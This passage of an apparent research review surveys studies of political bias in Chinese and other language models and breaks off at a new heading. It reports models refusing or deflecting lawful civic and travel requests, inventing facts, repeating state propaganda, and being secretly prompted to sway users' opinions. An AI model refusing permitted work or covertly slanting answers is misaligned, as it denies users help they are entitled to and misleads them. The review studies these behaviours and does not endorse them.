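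Technical standards specify a test for these principles. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by CEIAS, a Slovak think tank on Asia, reports that each developer must submit 2,000 questions. The model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of them, either by refusing or by answering within approved limits, and it may wrongly refuse no more than 5% of the harmless ones. The developer must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords. A developer can therefore pass by training its model either to refuse sensitive questions or to give the official position.

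The regulator counted 238 services that completed registration in 2024, and the total had reached 611 by November 2025. From April to July 2025 it also ran a campaign against the "abuse of AI technology". In its public report on the campaign, which Pan and Xu quote, the regulator said that Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict rules for collecting web pages, and that other companies had improved their filters for political content. The rules therefore affect training text as well as tuning and filters, so differences between Chinese and foreign models may not come from tuning alone.

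### Refusals and false answers

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the subjects from social media posts that censors had removed, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. Four of the models were Chinese: Baichuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot, all from 2023, and DeepSeek from 2025. The others were three GPT models and two versions of Llama 2. In nearly every case, the researchers asked each question in 100 separate conversations.

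In Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The foreign models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models also generally wrote shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals.

The difference in accuracy was less consistent. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it did not convey the key facts. An answer about George Orwell's *1984*, for example, had to identify the book as a novel and name the author. DeepSeek gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, but Baichuan and ChatGLM did so about 8% of the time, within the foreign models' range of 6% to 10%.

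The inaccurate answers followed three patterns:

- **Disputing the question.** Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one model replied that no official information in China described him as one.
- **Avoiding the subject.** Asked about internet censorship, one model wrote that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law, and did not mention the blocking of foreign websites.
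- **Inventing facts.** One model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

An invented answer may be a guess rather than a deliberate falsehood if censors have removed most Chinese text about Liu. Pan and Xu acknowledge that sparse knowledge can produce such errors.

To test other explanations, the researchers looked separately at 30 less sensitive topics, such as regulations, historical events and basic information about top leaders. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on these, so weaker technology or general caution cannot explain most of the gap on more sensitive topics. Missing training text could still contribute, because censorship removes text on the subjects where the models differ most. But the Chinese models also refused often in English, only somewhat less than in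 Chinese, and missing Chinese text alone is unlikely to cause that.

Pan and Xu warn that their comparison does not prove that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four, was the only one whose tested version predated the Measures. This timing fits a regulatory explanation, but ChatGLM's academic origins may also explain its lower rate. The 100 repeats make each model's figure precise, but four models, three of them from 2023, are not a good sample of Chinese AI.

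Refusals can also affect people who are not asking about politics. DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

### What kind of request a model refuses

A model with a high refusal rate may just be cautious. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for a political pattern by changing one feature of a request at a time. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful activities on 18 policy topics. Three versions of each request were identical except for the names of the cities and the government. One was set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in invented cities such as Kingsport and Fairhaven.

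Half the requests were for help mobilising people, for example through a petition or strike, and half were for help with writing or research that the user would do alone. Half of the requests supported the government's policy and half opposed it. The table gives refusal rates in English for four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and four American ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash).

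| Request | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Set in invented cities | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Mobilising people | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| Writing or research alone | 32.6% | 0.5% |

Kimi supplied a plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city but pointed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese. An earlier study, *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025), gives a similar example in which Qwen 2.5 refused a request about China but answered the equivalent one about France.

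Asking for help with mobilisation raised the Chinese models' refusal rate from 41.7% to 65.7% when the user opposed the government's policy, and from 23.6% to 53.7% when the user supported it. The models were thus more likely to refuse to help organise a rally for the government than to refuse to help write criticism that didn't involve mobilisation. For activities with no political content, organising raised the refusal rate by only 8 percentage points. Political scientists found a similar pattern more than a decade ago on Chinese social media, where censors left much criticism of the government online but removed posts that could bring people together.

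However, the models were less selective than the censors, because they still refused 42% of requests for help with solitary criticism. They could apparently distinguish such criticism from attempts to mobilise people. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, the three models that always complied classified 95.2% of the solitary criticism as not mobilising anyone.

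The two patterns may have causes other than Chinese law, because the American models also showed them, though more weakly. A developer anywhere might want its model to be careful with a request that could get the user arrested. Liu and colleagues also could not show that Chinese models as a group are especially strict about politics. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18 points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones, but this difference could easily arise by chance (p = 0.24), and it disappeared without the two most permissive American models.

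When the researchers repeated the test in Chinese, the effect of mobilisation stayed about the same, but the gap between requests set in China and abroad fell from 62 points to about 20. The Chinese models also *deflected* more often, meaning they avoided the task without openly declining it, for example by recommending official channels. Deflections made up 23% of answers in Chinese and 2% in English, so counting only refusals would make the models look more helpful in Chinese than they were.

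### Answering with the official position

Recent audits suggest that refusals are becoming a less reliable measure of bias in Chinese models. In tests for Vals AI in October 2026, Ozerov asked models hundreds of sensitive questions about China. DeepSeek's latest model refused often, but other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed official positions.

The models also differed greatly from one another. GLM-5.3 Flash, a Chinese model, answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights, and described extensive documentation of the violations. Chinese models held the top six places in Ozerov's ranking by pro-China lean, with DeepSeek R1 first, but Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro ranked below a South Korean model and three American ones. A model's country of origin is therefore only a rough guide to how it will answer.

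Forcing a yes-or-no answer sometimes changed Ozerov's results substantially, and Chinese models usually showed less lean when they ran inside software for coding agents. The results for a plain chatbot may therefore not hold for a model built into another product.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, measured refusals separately from answers that repeated official positions. They showed nine downloadable models photographs of subjects such as Xinjiang and the 1989 protests, or asked about the same subjects in text. A model judge checked 21,708 answers for *state-aligned framing*, meaning that they advanced the Chinese government's account. Calling the photograph of a man blocking tanks near Tiananmen Square "a military parade" would count. The table shows the results for four generations of Alibaba's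 Qwen.

| Model | State-aligned framing | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 4.8% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 21.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 33.0% | 4.6% |

Users can see a refusal and look elsewhere, but they may not notice a fluent false description. The trend comes from one company's models, though, and the later ones were slightly larger, which may have contributed. Framing is also hard to judge, and three human experts agreed with one another only moderately (0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement). The judge found fewer than half of the cases that most of the experts flagged, so the true rates are probably higher.

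Official positions can also appear in answers about other countries. CEIAS asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan, on subjects from food to human rights. Kimi K2.5's answer about how Australia views the international order soon turned to China's commitment to peace under the Communist Party. Such diversions depended more on the topic than on the country's relations with Beijing. A language model scored the answers, and CEIAS asked each question only once. It sent the questions through an outside service that may add its own instructions, so Kimi's own app might give different answers.

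### What the reports on Qwen add

Qwen has drawn particular attention because so many foreign companies use it, including Airbnb and Uber. By October 2026, people had downloaded it more than three billion times. That month, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* described an analysis that found Qwen did not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong.

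In another test that month, Interpretic AI, a company that publishes a version of Qwen with the restrictions removed, asked Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese 113 of Pan and Xu's sensitive questions. The model it used as a judge classified 98 of the answers (86.7%) as censored. The Chinese-language digest *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026) notes that Interpretic did not name the judge or report any human checks, and that no outside group had repeated the test.

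A benchmark from Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, covered 967 sensitive topics. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi, gave balanced answers 17% to 41% of the time on this benchmark. Aleph Alpha competes with these developers, so an independent replication would be useful too.

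Qwen's results on the CEIAS test were much milder. On the ten most sensitive topics, Qwen 3.5 inserted substantial Chinese official content in only about 14% of its answers about other countries. But it did so in 86% of its answers in English about those countries' policies on Taiwan, and in 97.5% of its answers about Taiwan itself. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, it first said that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. Qwen therefore seems to apply official positions strictly, but to a narrower range of subjects than Kimi or DeepSeek.

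Political associations may even affect work that does not ask for an opinion. Hirundo, another company that publishes a modified Qwen, had Qwen's coding model write the same web application for different clients. Attacks succeeded against 70% of the versions written for an American defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. But Hirundo chose this task because it showed the clearest gap of the 11 it tested, so the result may not apply to other programming work. Ozerov found that in routine tasks some models, including OpenAI's latest image model, inserted official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan belongs to China.

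Restrictions can survive when another company adapts a model. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, found that some Chinese models kept official Chinese positions after Japanese companies retrained them. At least part of the restriction must be in these models' weights, since the Chinese company's filters no longer apply.

Huang and colleagues recount that a US House select committee raised similar concerns in 2025, arguing that DeepSeek suppresses or alters political content without telling users. The audits support the concern about hidden changes, but Ozerov's results show that it applies to some Chinese models much more than to others.

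### Ko's test on Taiwan

In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (February 2026), Ju-Chun Ko draws the stronger conclusion that Chinese developers may have trained their models to promote Beijing's position to English speakers. Ko asked 17 models ten questions in traditional Chinese and in English, such as "Is Taiwan a country?" and "Who is the President of Taiwan?" An answer passed if it acknowledged that the Republic of China (Taiwan's official name) is sovereign and self-governing, and if it used none of the phrases on a list associated with Beijing. The table gives the number of passes for the six Chinese models.

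| Model | Traditional Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| MiniMax M2 | 5 | 6 |
| Qwen3 Max | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 0 |

Ko argues that Chinese training text would have made the Chinese answers worse, so the worse answers in English suggest deliberate tuning for foreign audiences. But only three of the six models did worse in English, two of them by a single question. Ko also asked each question only once per language.

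Only DeepSeek Chat's difference between the languages is statistically significant in Ko's analysis (p = 0.046), and that p-value relies on an approximation that works poorly for small samples. DeepSeek Chat passed four questions only in Chinese and none only in English. If each of the four had been equally likely to favour either language, all would favour the same one 2 × (½)⁴ = 12.5% of the time. Across the six models, 13 results differed between the languages, nine in favour of Chinese and four in favour of English. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 27% of the time.

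Ko's count of 15 inconsistent models out of 17 is also too high. According to the published results, five models had the same passes and failures in both languages, which leaves 12.

Even a reliable gap would not show intent. The Chinese questions used traditional characters, which may have led the models to draw on Taiwanese writing or to answer as if the user were Taiwanese. Asking in simplified characters as well would have tested this. Ko calls the propaganda explanation "speculative" in the discussion but states it more firmly in the abstract.

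Ko, a university teacher and member of Taiwan's parliament, scored the answers, and a second reviewer checked doubtful cases. Having a politician score the answers does not invalidate the results, especially as the questions and rules are public. But the test measures agreement with a particular view of Taiwan's status, so a model that neutrally explained both sides' claims could fail.

Other evidence on whether Chinese models are worse in English is mixed. Willison (2024) quotes a test in which Qwen 2 refused over 80% less often in Chinese than in English. In Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba’s AI Bias Problem*, Qwen was asked whether negative foreign opinion threatens China's security. It openly discussed the government's management of public opinion in Chinese and Danish, but its English answer was closer to the leadership's priorities. But when CEIAS asked about other countries' policies on Taiwan,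 the share of answers with substantial official content rose from 71% in English to 95% in Mandarin. That comparison uses far more answers than Ko's. Some versions of Qwen may well be stricter in English, but there is no good evidence that Chinese models generally are.

### Language or developer

Pan and Xu found that refusals depended more on the developer than on the language. In Lim and Röttger's writing tasks, the stance of the texts depended slightly more on the language than on the developer, with a mean Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.0663 between languages and 0.0559 between developers. These results are compatible because refusals and stance can have different causes. A developer can tune its model to refuse a subject, or filter the answers, in every language. When the model does write an answer, it may draw more on training text in the language of the question.

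The subject also matters. The table shows how much the balance of favourable and critical texts changed, in percentage points, calculated from Lim and Röttger's published shares. The language column gives the average size of a model's change between English and Chinese, and the developer column gives the average gap between the two American and the two Chinese models.

| Issues about | Effect of language | Effect of developer |
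|---|---|---|
| China | 34 | 17 |
| The United States | 8 | 21 |

The language mattered about twice as much as the developer on issues concerning China, but less than the developer on issues concerning the United States. Averaging over both sets of issues hides this difference.

The two effects also combine. On issues about China, the gap between the American and Chinese models was 9 points in English and 24 in Chinese. Ozerov also found much larger language differences in Chinese models than in American ones. But the effect of language varies widely among Chinese developers. On the ten most sensitive topics in the CEIAS test, GLM-5 inserted substantial official content in 8% of English answers and 62% of Mandarin ones, while Qwen 3.5 did so in about 14% of answers in both languages.

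Whether Chinese models are more sensitive to language than foreign ones can depend on whether the change is measured in percentage points or in odds. In the study by Yang and colleagues, state-aligned framing rose from 7.1% in English to 18.7% in Chinese for the Chinese models, an increase of 11.6 percentage points, and from 1.6% to 6.4% for the two foreign models, an increase of 4.8 points. But the odds of such framing rose more in the foreign models, by a factor of about 4.2, compared with about 3.0 in the Chinese models.

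In the same answers, refusals were slightly less common in Chinese than in English (3.4% against 4.9%), but state-aligned framing was nearly three times as common. The effect of the developer on framing is less certain. State-aligned framing was 3.2 times as common in Chinese models as in foreign ones by one model judge's ratings, but only 1.6 times as common by another's. With only two foreign models, the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

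Part of the language effect may come from what the prompt's language implies about the user. Ozerov found that telling a model it was running inside an American company generally reduced its pro-China lean. If a model treats simplified Chinese as a sign of a mainland user, its answers may reflect how its developer trained it to respond to such users, which would make the effects of language and developer hard to separate.

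DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked as the most favourable to China in both languages in Waight and colleagues' rerun, which suggests that the developer can matter a great deal even for stance. The rerun left out refused questions, so the ranking does not reflect the restrictions that led the model to refuse.

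## Chatbots that search the web

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so a political slant can come from the pages they find as well as from training and tuning. Search also lets new text influence answers much faster than training does. *AIの回答は、中国と日本の主張のどちらを根拠にしているのか* (Furuta, 2026) describes a test in which the BBC journalist Thomas Germain put an invented ranking of hot-dog-eating technology journalists on his own website. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Gemini were repeating it as fact.

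People often read such answers without opening a chatbot, because search engines show AI summaries above their results. Furuta cites a Reuters Institute survey of six countries in which 54% of people had seen an AI-generated answer in search results during the past week. Only 34% used generative AI themselves at least once a week.

### From question to cited answer

A chatbot with web search typically works in four steps:

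1. The model turns the question into one or more search queries, usually in the user's language.
2. A search engine selects and ranks pages from its index, a stored record of the pages it has collected.
3. The chatbot fetches some of those pages, or uses extracts that the search engine has saved.
4. The model writes an answer based on this material and cites some of the pages.

Language matters most directly in the first two steps, because a Chinese query mainly matches Chinese pages. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) notes that the same request in different languages may lead to different encyclopedias, institutions and commercial sites. Some languages have little independent text to find. In web data that Li and colleagues examined, state media made up as much as 17.8% of the Uyghur text.

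In the third step, language matters indirectly, because publishers in some countries block AI companies more often than others do. In the last step, the model's training can affect which pages it relies on and how it summarises them. An error in the answer can therefore come from the model or from a page it retrieved, as Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues point out in *生成エンジンにおける引用脆弱性の解明*. They found that official party websites supplied between about 21% and 90% of citations for political questions, so the cited pages often come from an organisation with a stake in the answer.

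Chatbots sometimes cite sources in a language other than the user's. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tracked citations for 14 days in six regional services. Although five of the services were not in English, English Wikipedia was the most cited source overall. For Russian questions, English Wikipedia and the *Guardian* together received 5.4% of citations, against 2.2% for RBC, the most cited Russian-language outlet. Some Russian users clearly received answers based on foreign reporting, though these shares are small and don't show that English pages outnumbered Russian ones.

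*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) compares outlets' shares of AI citations with their shares of web traffic. Outlets aimed at English readers had 40.1% of the traffic and 61.9% of the citations, although the data came mostly from English search terms. Among the other outlets, all the AI systems cited state media less than its traffic would predict, but the shortfall was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A preference for state media appeared when the researchers changed the language of the prompt. Popularity alone may therefore not explain when chatbots cite state outlets.

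### Disputes between Japan and China

*Japan's Vulnerability to Information Operations in the AI Era* (2026), from the Japan Institute of International Affairs, examines both chatbots' answers and the sources behind them. Its author, Kazuki Jinnai of the civic-technology group Code for Japan, tested nine models in August 2026: Claude, two generations of Gemini, GPT, Grok, Perplexity's Sonar, China's DeepSeek and Kimi, and Namazu, from the Japanese company Sakana AI.

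According to Furuta, Jinnai asked each model 15 yes-or-no questions about diplomacy and security, ten times each in Japanese, English and Chinese. The models also had to explain their answers and list the web addresses they relied on. They gave 3,976 of a possible 4,050 answers and listed 26,954 addresses.

Jinnai matched each question with a statement from the Chinese government or its media and counted the answers that agreed with it. One question was whether the view of history held by Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government shows a revival of militarism. "Yes" counted as Beijing's position, because the *People's Daily* and China's foreign ministry have repeatedly accused her government of a "new militarism".

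Answers matched Beijing's position 16.8% of the time in Japanese, 21.6% in English and 33.8% in Chinese. The cited sources also changed with the language. *日智庫：中文問AI 三成答案偏中* (陳, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, adds that 22.0% of the sources cited for Chinese questions were on .cn domains. This share is only a rough guide to state influence, because private companies also use .cn and some state outlets use .com.

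Search cannot explain the whole difference between languages. Kimi and DeepSeek both matched Beijing's position more than 60% of the time in Chinese, so the other seven models averaged less than about 26%. Jinnai used DeepSeek through a programming interface that does not search the web, so DeepSeek's answers, including any web addresses it listed, came from the model alone.

The two Chinese models also gave the most unusual answers about human rights in Xinjiang. Most models said in every language that serious abuses were taking place. Kimi denied the abuses in nine of ten Chinese answers and refused to answer in Japanese and English. DeepSeek denied them nine times out of ten in Chinese in July, but only once in August. Since DeepSeek had no web search, Jinnai attributes the change to the model.

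The results also varied widely by issue. The table gives some of the figures for questions in English.

| Issue | Answers citing a Japanese government site | Answers matching Beijing's position |
|---|---|---|
| Senkaku Islands, treated water from Fukushima, ability to strike enemy bases | Over 60% on each | 0–1% |
| Takaichi's remarks on Taiwan in November 2025 | 3.3% | 55.6% |
| Takaichi government's view of history | 2.2% | 62.2% |
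| Visits to the Yasukuni war shrine | 24.4% | 86.7% |

Japan's foreign and defence ministries have dedicated pages explaining the three issues in the first row. No government page explained Takaichi's remarks on Taiwan, and the only material on the militarism charge was two denials in press conference records. Xinhua, the state broadcaster CGTN, a Chinese military site and the *People's Daily* were among the most cited sources on that charge.

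This pattern suggests that publishing an explanation helps, but the issues differ in other ways. Jinnai suggests in an interview, *日本は「土俵にいない」* (Furuta, 2026), that endorsements from international bodies also matter. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, has supported Japan's account of the treated water.

Yasukuni is a clear exception, because models often cited the Japanese government and still agreed with Beijing. Other governments, including South Korea's, also object to visits to the shrine, so a model could take this position without relying on a Chinese source. Jinnai cautions that the measure does not show whether an answer is wrong or whether China intended to influence it. A model that tends to answer "yes" would also score higher on questions such as the one about militarism.

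### Sites that block AI crawlers

The models cited 8,471 sources for the English questions. Chinese state and party media accounted for 690 of them (8.1%), while 19 large Japanese newspapers, news agencies and broadcasters accounted for 99 (1.2%). The public broadcaster NHK had nine. Across all three languages, the 19 Japanese outlets had 648 citations, slightly fewer than the BBC's 655.

One reason is that many Japanese outlets block AI companies' crawlers. A site can list the crawlers it disallows in a public file called robots.txt, but this works only if the crawlers' operators comply. It can also reject the crawlers' requests with a firewall.

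A site may allow one crawler and block another, depending on what the crawler is for. On 21 August, Jinnai tested 52 Japanese government sites. Crawlers that build search indexes could reach all 52, but those that gather pretraining text could not reach five, including the sites of the defence and economy ministries. Programs that fetch a page while a chatbot prepares an answer could not reach eight, which also included the foreign ministry's site.

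China's foreign and defence ministries were open to these programs. The US State Department was open in August but closed by 3 September, and the US defence department was already closed. No Japanese ministry had announced a policy of blocking AI, and Japan's foreign ministry had no robots.txt file. Its firewall may have been set only to stop hackers.

Blocking does not fully explain which government pages the models used. The foreign and defence ministries rejected requests sent while a chatbot was answering, yet models cited government sites in more than 60% of their English answers on issues those ministries had explained. Search engines could still index the pages and supply extracts from them. Jinnai also tested this kind of access only through Anthropic's system, so other chatbots may have been able to fetch the pages directly. For the two Takaichi questions, the lack of a suitable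 page was probably a bigger obstacle than the firewall.

The problem is harder for news organisations to solve. As with training text, Jinnai notes, independent media have more financial reason than state outlets to block crawlers. When major Japanese sources are missing, models use sites such as Nippon.com and *Japan Forward* instead. NHK does not keep its articles online for long, so admitting crawlers would not make its older reporting available.

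The count for Japanese outlets in English is probably also low because most of them publish mainly in Japanese, whereas CGTN and Xinhua produce large amounts of news in English. Jinnai's figures do not show how many more citations the Japanese outlets would receive if they removed their blocks and changed nothing else.

Blocking may also affect some chatbots more than others. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* notes that AI companies differ in how well they comply with robots.txt, and that critics have publicly accused Grok of evading restrictions. A company that respects publishers' restrictions could have fewer independent sources than one that ignores them.

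### Tests with false claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells its data, tests chatbots with claims it has already found to be false. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports the company's July 2026 audit, which used ten such claims spread by Chinese state media or pro-China social media users. Five were about Taiwan and five targeted the West.

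The test covered 11 chatbots in English and Mandarin, with three prompts for each claim: one neutral, one worded as if the claim were true, and one written as if by someone trying to produce disinformation. The main results exclude the third kind of prompt, leaving 220 answers in each language.

The chatbots repeated the false claims in 24% of English answers and 33% of Mandarin ones. If all the answers were independent, the nine-point gap would have a 95% interval of about 1 to 17 points. But the answers concern only ten claims, so a different selection of claims could change the result. Eight chatbots did worse in Mandarin, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English. The figures for single chatbots are especially uncertain. For example, Meta AI's rate rose from 10% in English to 25% in Mandarin because it repeated the claims in five answers instead of two.

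One false claim was that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te. Mistral's chatbot answered in English that there was no credible evidence for this, but in Mandarin it confirmed the claim and cited Xinhua. An English-language source may not be independent either. Copilot supported the same claim with an article from AmigoNews, which publishes in English but is operated by Chinese state media employees, according to a French government agency.

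| False claims about | Repeated in English | Repeated in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 33% | 38% |
| The West | 15% | 25% |

Lin and Blachez suggest that Chinese state media dominate the results on Taiwan because few foreign outlets report its local news. That would also explain why the language gap is smaller for Taiwan than for the West, since an English search would also find few foreign reports.

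The researchers attribute the overall gap between languages to the sources available, but they did not repeat the test with search switched off, so some of the answers could have come from training. In a separate count, 7% of English answers and 18% of Mandarin ones contained common Chinese propaganda phrases, which a model can produce without searching the web.

Chatbots usually do not repeat Chinese falsehoods, which is compatible with the Japanese results. In NewsGuard's test, 67% of Mandarin answers did not repeat the claim, and in Jinnai's, about 66% of Chinese answers did not match Beijing's position. The tests measure different things, so the figures are similar only by coincidence, but neither test shows chatbots adopting Beijing's position most of the time.

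The high rates in the Japanese report come from particular questions. A search can find a correction of a false claim about a petition, or at least show that no reliable outlet has reported it. But whether a government's view of history amounts to militarism is a matter of judgment, and the model may mostly find pages by people who make that accusation. A yes-or-no format then prevents it from describing the disagreement. A chatbot can therefore reject an event that a government invented but accept that government's interpretation of a real one.

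NewsGuard's audits should also be compared with care, because some count refusals as failures. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, August 2026) reported that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. Refusals accounted for most of the difference. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) found failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, but it also counted answers that gave no information as failures. The 33% in the July audit is therefore not evidence that chatbots have improved.

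### Separating the search from the model

For any query language, the rate at which a chatbot's answers take a given position depends on which pages it finds and what the model does with them:

p(position | language) = Σ p(pages | language) × p(position | pages, language)

The sum is over every set of pages the search might return. The query language can affect both factors, but an audit of finished answers measures only their combined effect.

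In an invented example, a search returns mostly state media 20% of the time in English and 60% of the time in Chinese. In both languages, the model takes the state's position 50% of the time when it gets mostly state media and 10% of the time otherwise. Overall, it takes the state's position 18% of the time in English (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10%) and 34% of the time in Chinese (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10%), and the whole difference comes from the search.

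Now suppose 20% of searches in both languages return mostly state media, but in Chinese the model takes the state's position 70% of the time after those searches and 25% of the time after the others. The Chinese rate is again 34% (0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 25%), but the whole difference between the languages now comes from the model.

Citations help only partly to tell these cases apart. They don't show which pages the model retrieved but didn't use, or which pages the search engine had in its index but ranked too low. A model may also add a citation to support a view that came from its training. Some citations are also hard to trace. Gemini, for instance, gives redirect addresses that researchers' software could not convert into the original addresses.

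Researchers could separate the causes by saving the pages a chatbot retrieves in each language and translating them. Giving the model the same pages with the question in Chinese and then in English would show the effect of the model's own bias. Keeping the question in one language and swapping the pages would show the effect of the search results. To find out whether the index or its ranking was responsible for those results, researchers would also need the search engine's full list of matching pages.

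## Experiments on people who read slanted answers

Audits compare answers but do not show whether slanted answers change people's opinions. That depends on how often people ask chatbots about politics and how much a conversation can change their views. There is some evidence on how often Chinese-speaking users ask, but the experiments on opinion come mainly from the United States and Britain.

### What people ask in Chinese

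Waight and colleagues looked for political requests among WildChat's 122,958 Chinese conversations with ChatGPT. They read a random sample of 1,003 from the 21,557 conversations that contain political keywords, and found 98 about Chinese politics. That implies about 2,100 such conversations, or 1.7% of the Chinese conversations. The true share may be higher, because a keyword search misses requests that use other words.

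They report that in 50% of the political requests, users asked ChatGPT to write something, usually for school or work. In another 30%, users sought information or an opinion, and in 18.4% they asked for help with existing writing, such as proofreading or translation. The counts are 46, 29 and 18 of the 98 requests, so the first share is closer to 47%. With a sample this small, the true share could be from about 37% to 57%. WildChat's users received free access in exchange for their transcripts, so they may not be typical.

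Some of the questions, such as how to evaluate the former premier Li Keqiang, leave plenty of room for slant. A student who wants an essay may not care what the model's answer implies about the Party, but as Waight and colleagues point out, the student still reads it, and so does whoever receives the essay.

### Models with a hidden lean

In the best-known early experiment on AI-assisted writing, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had people write with an opinionated assistant. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) cites it as evidence that biased AI text can shape attitudes on controversial issues, often without people's awareness. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports that some experiments on assistants that suggest text found an influence and others did not.

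Fisher's group tested conversations instead. They recruited 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, and randomly assigned each to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions gave each version its political slant or neutrality. The participants knew they would be using an AI model but not that it might be biased.

In the first task, participants gave their opinion on two little-known subjects, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to end), then asked the model about each and gave their opinion again. On subjects that conservatives usually support, Democrats who talked to the conservative model had about 2.7 times the odds of a more conservative shift as Democrats who talked to the neutral one. The liberal model moved Republicans the other way, with about 0.45 times the odds of those who talked to the neutral model. On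 subjects that liberals usually support, the conservative model moved both parties, but the liberal model had no more effect than the neutral one. The neutral model had already made people more favourable to these subjects, so even a balanced introduction can change opinions on something unfamiliar.

In the second task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among four services. After talking to the conservative model, Democrats cut education spending by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. After talking to the liberal model, Republicans cut public safety spending by 6.6 points and raised education spending by 5.0.

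In the first task, most participants were not looking for political advice. About 81% of their opening questions asked what the subject was, and only about 6% of participants wanted the model's opinion. In the budget task, the three versions of the model used similar persuasive techniques but emphasised different things, such as safety and the sacrifices of veterans in the conservative version and a more equitable society in the liberal one. Many Chinese and English answers about China differ in a similar way, often in what they mention and what they leave out.

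When Fisher and colleagues asked afterwards whether the model was biased, 54% of participants given a biased model said yes. Guessing would have produced about 50%, since two of the four possible answers meant yes. People who noticed the bias shifted about as much as those who did not, although the sample was too small to rule out that noticing it gave some protection.

Knowledge of AI may have slightly reduced the influence of slanted answers. Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people shifted less on the conservative topics, but the evidence from the budget task was weak. The researchers could not assign this knowledge at random, so those participants may have differed in other ways. The experiment measured only immediate effects.

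### Models that nobody told to take a side

Fisher's models were instructed to give slanted answers, whereas the language gap in ChatGPT's answers about China was probably unintended. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test of an unintended slant. Its 1,523 American participants each considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, random assignment determined whether a participant first had a three-minute conversation with a model and, if so, which kind.

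The researchers had already measured the politics of 43 models, so for each topic they could pick some of the most conservative and most liberal ones. They told the model to argue its side in some conversations, and in others only to stay on topic and otherwise behave naturally. Participants then said whether they supported the proposal.

Models that answered naturally had no detectable effect (−0.2 percentage points). The estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. Telling a model to argue its side increased its effect by 10.6 points. Conservative arguments roughly doubled the odds that a participant took the conservative position, and liberal arguments cut those odds by about a third.

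This is the strongest evidence against assuming that a biased model produces biased users. One likely reason is that a model's lean on survey questions hardly shows in ordinary conversation. Aldahoul and colleagues also gave five newer models the political questions that real users had put to ChatGPT, and had three other models judge both these answers and ChatGPT's originals. Between 64% and 81% of each model's answers counted as neutral. Another likely reason is that most Americans already have views on gun control and taxes, whereas Fisher's group deliberately chose obscure subjects.

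The result may not carry over to Chinese answers about China, because their slant is easier to see. In the test with users' questions, the balance of liberal and conservative answers differed by 17 percentage points between the most and least liberal models. In Lim and Röttger's writing tasks on China, the balance of favourable and critical texts changed by 17 to 43 points when the same model wrote in Chinese instead of English. The two studies classified texts differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people reading in Chinese may see a stronger slant than Aldahoul's participants did.

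In this experiment, familiarity with language models, following the news, and interest in politics made no detectable difference to how far people's views moved. But participants resisted more when a model argued against their own party.

### Models told to persuade

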